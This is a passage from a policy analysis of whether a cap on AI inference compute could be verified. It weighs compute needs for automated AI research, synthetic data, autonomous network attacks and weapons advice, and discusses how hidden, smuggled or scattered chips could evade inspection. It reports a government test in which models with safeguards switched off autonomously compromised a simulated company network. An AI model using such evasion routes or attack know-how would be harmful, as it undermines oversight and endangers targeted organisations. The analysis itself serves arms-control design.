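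A comparison of two open models from OpenAI suggests that extra inference helps a weak model least on hard tasks. OpenAI used nine times as much computing to train gpt-oss-120b as gpt-oss-20b. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each increase in tokens. On an easier test of agents, the smaller model gained more.

These results have several weaknesses:

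- There are few public results for any one combination of training compute, token use and release date, and most are for mathematics, science and other work with checkable answers.
- Developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute, so Epoch AI's figures for them are estimates with wide margins.
- The study counts tokens, and a token from a small model takes less computing. If the model with a tenth of the training had a third of the parameters, 25 times as many tokens would take only about eight times as much computing.
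- The models also differ in age and training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training compute.

Ruiloba Portilla looked at single benchmark runs and did not study what happens when a model makes many attempts and a filter picks the best. This is the study's most important gap for a limit on inference, because an operator could easily divide such attempts among scattered machines.

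Caparelli Piochi's conference poster, *The Inference Gap*, agrees with Ord. It notes that DeepSeek-R1, trained with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. This shows that a model below the European threshold can be very capable, but R1's performance may be due as much to its training method as to its long reasoning. The poster proposes that providers declare the largest reasoning budget they allow and test for dangerous capabilities at that budget, but anyone who runs open weights privately can set a higher one.

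On this evidence, the owner of a hidden server could use extra inference to make up for perhaps a tenfold shortfall in training, on a limited number of tasks. A single long run looks unlikely to make up for a thousandfold shortfall, and nobody has shown how much repeated attempts would add.

### Automated AI research

Of the four uses considered here, the case for a cap is strongest for automated AI research. The worry is that a developer could run so many AI researchers that its models improve much faster than governments or safety researchers can respond. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* describes it as a system for well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated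 researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said it aims to run these systems on hundreds of thousands of chips, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. If 200,000 H100s all ran a model like K2.6, they would have room for up to 1.9 million agents with long contexts. The number would be lower if the model were larger or if the agents needed some of the chips for experiments.

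Current use is probably much smaller. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If it has 2,000 researchers and an agent-workday means one agent working for a day, that would be 6,200 agents, which about 660 H100s could run at the same density. The true figure could be several times higher, since OpenAI's models may be larger than K2.6, but it would still be a small fraction of the 1.74 million H100e the company used at the end of 2025.

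The estimates therefore range from about a thousand chips to several hundred thousand. They describe one company's current and planned use, which may be quite different from the amount that would be dangerous. Nobody has established how much faster research goes with ten or a hundred times as many agents. Experiments may also limit the pace of research, because agents have to train a model to test each new idea.

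A developer could in principle spread 200,000 chips across 12,500 offices, with sixteen in each, but it would struggle to hide a project of that size. Experiments that train large models would also still need fast links.

### Generating data to train a stronger model

Ord's second concern is that developers could use inference to produce better training data. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero is the classic example. It started with a weak model that evaluated moves without searching ahead. Two copies of the model played 25,000 games against each other, searching through thousands of possible continuations before each move. The search made them stronger but slow. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the moves the search had chosen, so it could play nearly as well without searching. Repeating these two steps produced a stronger player each time.

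A developer might use a language model to generate many proofs or computer programs, keep the ones that pass a check, and train the next model on them. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for this are in place, though public data cannot show whether developers are carrying out the whole process. The cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index fell about 73-fold a year by one calculation and 27-fold by another, which makes long, high-quality answers much cheaper to produce.

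How much data a stronger model would need is unknown, but the cost of a given amount is easy to estimate. With sixteen H100s and a large batch, K2.6 produces about 700 tokens per second per chip. One trillion tokens would then take:

10^12 ÷ 700 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 400,000 chip-hours

About 550 chips could do that in a month. If only one attempt in 100 were good enough to keep, the work would take 55,000 chips. The work divides well among many sites, as INTELLECT-2 showed on a small scale.

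The operator then has to train on the data. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 32 billion active parameters on one trillion tokens would take about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. That exceeds the 10^23 FLOP limit that MIRI's draft treaty sets on further training of an existing model. An inference cap would make the data more expensive, but a training limit applies to the step that produces the stronger model, and inspectors have better ways to detect training than inference.

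### A cyberattack by a few agents

A network attack needs far less computing. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
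| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No successes | | |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

The network, called Zero Energy, followed many standard defensive practices. The institute had deliberately left a weak route into some earlier test networks, but not into this one. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, might have succeeded with more time or tokens, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

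Other conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Automated controls protected the network, but no security team was watching it. The network was smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users, which meant fewer ways in but also less to explore. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The test therefore measured the models' ability to move through a network more than their ability to break into one from outside, and it did not measure whether they could have avoided detection.

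Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware, in which the older of the two successful models solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none in the top category, "Elite".

The cost can be converted to chip-hours with rental prices:

chip-hours ≈ cost ÷ rental price per chip-hour

In mid-October an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour and was advertised at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At those prices, $168 would rent one for 48 to 61 hours. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median of $5.45 an hour for the newest group of chips, at which $168 would cover 31 hours. Across these prices, $168 would keep two to four chips working continuously for a run of 15.4 hours.

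The real number of H100-hours is probably lower, because the price of using a model normally includes the developer's profit. Even 61 H100-hours at full 16-bit speed come to 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1/400,000 of a 10^26 FLOP training run.

But four chips might not be enough to run the model. OpenAI does not publish the model's size, and one as large as K2.6 needs at least eight H100s just to hold the weights. Each run costs little because many users share each replica. An attacker with a private replica on sixteen H100s would use about 250 chip-hours in the same time, though they could run other attacks on the spare capacity.

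The attacker would also need the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra, which are closed. ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists the model as proprietary and available through OpenAI and clouds such as Amazon's and Microsoft's. Customers of these services face safeguards that the institute had switched off. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told The Guardian it had tightened these safeguards before launch. OpenAI reserves a more permissive version for approved security users.

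That protection may not last, since open models have recently trailed closed ones by about six or seven months on cyber tasks. If that lag held, anyone with a suitable server could run a comparable model around mid-2027. The AI Security Institute cautions that its earlier measurements of the lag do not predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps in ability.

A cap on total computing would barely restrict such attacks, because a thousand attempts at 61 chip-hours each would need only 85 H100s for a month.

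### Expert help for one malicious user

A person who wants help with a biological or chemical weapon may need even less computing. Suppose the conversation produces 100,000 tokens of output, about the length of a novel. K2.6 would need 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP to generate them, which an H100 at full 16-bit speed performs in under seven seconds. A gaming card running a smaller model could generate the same amount in roughly 20 to 70 minutes.

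Even with heavy use of extra inference, the total would be small. If the user had the model answer everything 1,000 times, it would write 100 million tokens. Sixteen H100s could do that in about two and a half hours, or 40 chip-hours, because the attempts can share a batch. Ord therefore warns that extra inference could increase some risks of misuse. An attacker with only a few hard tasks can use a lot of inference on each, so more models become good enough to do them.

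Extra inference helps most where a solution is easy to check, according to Ord. Generating many answers is useful only if the user can recognise a correct one. A hacking agent can check whether a login worked, but a novice may have no way to tell which of several laboratory procedures is correct without trying them. Extra computing may therefore help less with weapons advice than with hacking, and the model's reliability may matter more.

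These figures give the computing needed for a conversation of a certain length. The minimum needed for a successful weapon cannot be estimated from token counts, because it also depends on the user's skill, materials and laboratory work. Still, any plausible number of tokens is tiny by a verifier's standards.

### Which harms a cap could reduce

| Use | Approximate computing | Effect of a cap on total inference |
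|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research at the scale OpenAI plans | Hundreds of thousands of chips, running continuously | Could restrict it substantially |
| One trillion tokens of training data | 400,000 to 40 million H100-hours | Could slow it, though a training limit is more direct |
| One attack like those on Zero Energy | About 30 to 60 chip-hours at rental prices | Almost none |
| 100,000 tokens of expert advice | A few chip-minutes, or 40 chip-hours with 1,000 attempts | None |

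The table's first row supports the view that scale is what makes inference dangerous. A million agents that each do the work of a good researcher might change the pace of a whole field, while a single one would only add to the thousands of researchers already in it. A developer can have that many agents soon after it finishes training a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model could run millions of copies of it, a figure Ord treats as central to how suddenly a new model affects the world. A cap that cut the number of copies by 90 per cent would slow a project that relied on so many agents, even if inspectors missed some servers.

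The opposing view, that one capable copy is enough, applies to network attacks and weapons advice. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra mattered far more in the institute's test than a few extra chips would have. One successful attack on a hospital or a power company could be serious without being repeated many times. For harms like these, the fourth premise is true, and even a small amount of unmonitored inference would defeat a limit.

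Dangerous uses that don't need concentrated computing depend on who can run the model without its safeguards. That group always includes the developer, and may include the developer's government or anyone who steals the weights. Once a developer publishes the weights, the group includes everyone with enough hardware. The relevant controls are therefore security for closed weights, decisions about which models to release, and screening by the companies that host models.

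Ord argues that as models need more computing per task, stolen or published weights become less useful to someone who wants to run them at scale, because that person still has to pay for the chips. The weights may become more useful, however, to someone with a single target. A state that stole a frontier model and obeyed a strict cap would have too few chips to run a million agents on AI research, but it could still attack other countries' networks from one server.

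## Monitoring the large providers and tolerating the rest

One server may be enough for a network attack, but running a million AI researchers would take hundreds of thousands of chips. An agreement aimed at projects of that size could focus its checks on the largest operators and leave some smaller users uncounted. Its success would depend on how much computing power went uncounted and how much of it a single actor could combine.

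### Four levels of checking

The table combines the methods from earlier sections into one possible system. The upper boundary is roughly the size below which satellite images become unreliable, and the lower one is the limit in the MIRI draft treaty.

| Hardware | Checks | What the checks could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Sites with more than 10,000 H100e | Continuous, with cameras, power sensors and repeat runs of sampled work | The number of chips, and how much inference they ran, within a margin of error |
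| Clusters of more than 16 and up to 10,000 H100e | Declarations, audits and surprise inspections | That the declared chips are present, and the most they could have done |
| AI chips in smaller clusters | Sales records | Whether one buyer is accumulating chips |
| Gaming cards, laptops and phones | None | Nothing |

Much of the equipment for continuous checks does not exist yet, and even perfect equipment would cover only declared chips. Cankaya and colleagues describe undeclared hardware as "fully outside" the scope of their traffic-fingerprinting device.

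For mid-sized clusters, inspectors could assume that every chip ran at full speed and count that total towards the cap. An operator whose chips were often idle could then volunteer for closer checks to get a lower count.

Sales records would have to identify the final buyer, because a company could buy sixteen chips from each of ten dealers. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues forbids owners of exempt chips from rotating them among sites to defeat monitoring.

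Scher and colleagues also give a faster schedule for the staged start described earlier. Authorities would register clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100 and those above 16 within two years. They would never register single chips. The researchers assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few very large clusters hold most of the chips. If so, authorities would register most chips quickly, even though most clusters would take much longer.

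Governments could bring in small owners by buying their chips or by offering cheap electricity to owners who move their chips into monitored buildings. They could also buy broken chips so that nobody repairs them for use elsewhere.

### What the system would leave uncounted

The unmonitored residual has four parts:

residual = exempt capacity + hidden capacity + capacity in non-parties + excluded military capacity

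Errors at monitored sites have a similar effect. If sensors had a 5 per cent margin of error, operators with 14 million H100e between them could conceal the work of 700,000. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheating state could combine several small violations, such as unaccounted-for work at declared sites and work at hidden ones.

The size of the residual does not by itself show whether it is tolerable. For any one prohibited use, the test is:

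largest amount one actor could gather < amount the use requires

For a project that needs 200,000 chips, a million unmonitored chips belonging to a million unrelated owners might pass this test, but 200,000 chips in a single hidden building would fail it. If the prohibited use needs only one server, almost any set of unmonitored chips would fail.

### The residual at the end of 2025

Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and the five largest hyperscalers owned 71 per cent of the stock, according to Epoch AI. If an agreement covered only those five, it would leave out:

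29 per cent × 20 million = 5.8 million H100e

That is 3.3 times the 1.74 million that OpenAI used for all its work. Some of the chips sold were not yet running. If 12 to 16 million H100e were in operation, with the same ownership shares, the residual would be 3.5 to 4.6 million, still at least twice what OpenAI used.

The residual shrinks as the agreement covers more owners. The table assumes that xAI owned 3 per cent of the stock and Chinese companies 5 per cent. It also assumes that half of the remaining 21 per cent belonged to neoclouds large enough to inspect, which is a guess.

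| Owners covered | H100e left out | Compared with OpenAI's use |
|---|---|---|
| Five largest hyperscalers | 5.8 million (29%) | 3.3 times |
| Also xAI and all Chinese companies | 4.2 million (21%) | 2.4 times |
| Also the large neoclouds | 2.1 million (10.5%) | 1.2 times |
| Every owner investigators could trace | About 1 million (5%) | 0.6 times |

The last row uses Koopmanschap and Barten's rough estimate of how many chips would remain untraced. They treat this number as an upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

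The table assumes that inspectors could check everything a covered company owned. A more realistic estimate has to include exemptions and non-parties. Suppose the United States and China both join, and:

- one million H100e remain hidden;
- exempt small clusters hold 1 per cent of the stock, or 200,000;
- each country excludes 5 per cent of its computing for military use, or 820,000 in total;
- a third of the 3.6 million H100e in other countries, or 1.2 million, stays closed to inspectors.

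The residual would then be about 3.2 million H100e, or 16 per cent of the stock. It would be somewhat smaller if some of the hidden chips were also in non-parties. Nearly two thirds of the residual comes from military exclusions and non-parties, and only about a sixteenth from small clusters. The assumptions are rough, but they suggest that membership and the size of the military exclusion may matter more to a cap on total computing than the lowest size threshold.

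### Smuggling as a real example of hidden capacity

American export controls show how much hardware can escape a system that is meant to track it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about 3 per cent of the world stock and a third of China's total.

The researchers made two estimates and combined them. For the first, they added up the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100e. They then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators had probably detected about a quarter of all smuggling. For the second, they multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each was likely to sell. The two estimates were 530,000 and 700,000 H100e.

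Two alleged schemes account for about 90 per cent of the alleged diversions. One involves employees of the server maker Supermicro, and the other involves the cloud company Megaspeed. Large schemes may be easier to detect, so this does not show that small ones are rare. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, many selling dozens of chips a month.

An inference agreement might work better if China joined. Selling the smuggled chips is legal in China, so Chinese authorities currently have little reason to look for them. But if the Chinese government wanted to keep the chips hidden, American inspectors would again have to rely on indirect evidence.

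### A constant share of a growing stock

One per cent of 20 million H100e is 200,000, enough for 12,500 clusters of sixteen H100s. By late 2026, when the stock was probably 40 to 50 million, 1 per cent would have been enough for 25,000 to 31,000 such clusters. If the stock tripled every year from the end of 2025, 1 per cent of it would be 1.8 million H100e by the end of 2027, slightly more than OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

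Epoch AI's estimates of smuggled computing tripled from 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, roughly in line with the 2.7-fold growth in the amount of new computing installed worldwide.

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. This is correct for a project that needs a certain amount of computing, but two rivals that mainly want to keep pace with each other would care more about the share.

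The number of hidden chips need not grow. If inspectors tracked all new chips, hidden ones could come only from older stock, as Koopmanschap and Barten note. One million hidden chips would fall from 5 per cent of all chips to 0.6 per cent in two years if the total kept tripling every year. Exempt clusters and non-parties could keep buying chips, so their part of the unmonitored stock would grow unless the agreement also limited sales. Even a fixed number of chips would produce more output each year as models became more efficient.

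### Work moving to less monitored hardware

A cap on the largest providers would encourage customers and chip buyers to go elsewhere. If the five hyperscalers had to stay at 14.2 million H100e while everyone else's computing tripled in a year, the others would end up with more, at 17.4 million.

Export controls have already had a similar effect. In April 2025 the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier controls on China. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between then and July. Other causes may have contributed, but Epoch AI thinks the tighter rules added to the incentive to smuggle.

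The MIRI draft treaty would make it illegal to break up a cluster to escape the limit. On the first day, officials would go to the major data centres to stop anyone from removing chips, supported by aerial surveillance. These measures would help keep existing hardware in place, but customers could still move their work to other providers. A business that could not get enough tokens from Microsoft could buy them from a smaller host, which would then have more money to buy chips.

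Inspectors could track the prices that exempt hosts charge. If these hosts can charge much more than before for the same open model, customers are probably using them to avoid the cap. Limiting chip production would be a more direct remedy because it would restrict every buyer at once.

### The difficulty of gathering scattered chips

Consumer devices are especially hard to pool for training. *Plan A*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes how the United States and China might jointly control AI chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, *Plan A* estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, too many to enlist in secret. This estimate does not apply to inference, which is much easier to divide among devices.

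Secrecy would be the main obstacle to pooling scattered servers. As before, assume each site with sixteen H100s has a 1 per cent chance per year that somebody reports it. Someone who wanted at least an even chance of going a year without a report could use at most 68 sites:

0.99^68 ≈ 50 per cent

Those sites would hold about 1,100 chips. If the risk per site were 0.1 per cent, the limit would be about 11,000 chips. A project that needed 200,000 chips would have 12,500 sites and could expect between 12 and 125 reports a year. Such a project would do better with a few large hidden sites, though Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 H100e would be hard to hide.

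Operators would not need to hide their clusters if the clusters were legally exempt. A marketplace could openly send requests to thousands of independent hosts, each below the threshold. Scher and Thiergart note that cryptocurrency miners already pool their hardware. An agreement could close this gap by treating the marketplace as the operator of all the chips it directs. The marketplace would have to advertise to attract customers, so inspectors could find it too.

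### How a rival might react to the uncertainty

Suppose two states each accept a cap of 2 million H100e, and each believes the other is hiding between 290,000 and 1.6 million more, the range in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate. Each would then put its rival's total at 2.3 to 3.6 million. A cautious government would plan for 3.6 million, or 1.8 times its own declared capacity.

A state that suspects its rival of hiding chips might hide some of its own, which would justify the rival's suspicion. It might also demand more intrusive inspections or leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect that if states handed over chips voluntarily, the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding some. They concede that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a rival's secret project against the danger of ending the agreement and racing to superintelligence themselves.

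A declared reserve would be a less damaging response. Each state could keep extra chips switched off under inspection and restart them if it caught the other cheating. But to offset the worst case in this example, each would need 1.6 million idle H100e, almost as many as it was allowed to run. A reserve that large would be expensive, and either state could use it to break the agreement suddenly.

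### Size-based rules in the United States

American rules already put heavier duties on large AI developers, though their thresholds are mostly unrelated to inference. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

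The White House has a voluntary accord with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Reuters reported in December 2026 that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

The main duties under these measures concern safety practices, and a company could fulfil them without showing how many chips it uses or how many tokens it produces. Revenue is also a poor guide to the amount of inference, since a developer that gives away its weights may earn little while other companies run its model on thousands of servers. A host that only serves other developers' models is not a frontier developer.

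The accord leaves out Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five largest owners of AI chips. Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division together owned roughly 40 per cent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so an auditor would also need records from their cloud providers. The new audits could still give governments some useful experience, since auditors who already visit a company could later check its chip records.

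### Whether to accept the residual

The case for leaving small owners unmonitored is strongest when the concern is projects that need a great deal of computing under one actor's control, because scattered owners would struggle to combine their chips. Scher and Thiergart add that actors with more computing tend to have more capable AI. Monitoring the largest users may therefore be enough if the aim is to control the most capable systems at any given time. Extending checks to consumer devices would also invade the privacy of a huge number of people.

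*Plan A* tolerates a small share of undetected chips for similar reasons. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), it expects inspectors to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips and calculates that a country using the other 1.5 per cent for a secret military AI project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If China had about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, 1.5 per cent would be 30,000. Expecting so few to stay hidden looks optimistic given an estimated 660,000 smuggled chips, although customer records and Chinese cooperation would help inspectors find many of those. The decade is also the time needed to develop a much stronger AI, and a state could use an existing dangerous model without that delay.

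Arms control has a precedent for exempting activity that is hard to detect. Scher and colleagues point out that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests for this reason. The treaty lasted, but the United States and the Soviet Union continued testing underground for decades. States can evidently accept a partial limit, but they may expand the permitted activity to replace what they have given up.

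The most serious objection is that nobody can measure the rest well enough to know that it is tolerable. Smuggling into China is one of its better-studied parts, and even there the high estimate is more than five times the low one. A cap would also push work towards hardware that inspectors could not count, and if they lowered the threshold in response, they would have to search for even smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart think monitoring the world's 50 largest data centres might be enough under favourable conditions, but they expect verification will probably have to cover much more computing over time.

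This objection rules out a precise cap on total inference. Two states could not confirm that they were within 5 per cent of each other if 16 per cent of the world's computing was uncounted. The objection is weaker against a looser cap that covers large neoclouds as well as hyperscalers and aims only to stop either side gaining a tenfold lead. To gain such a lead in secret, a state that had declared 2 million H100e would need to hide another 18 million, nearly as many as the whole world had bought by the end of 2025.
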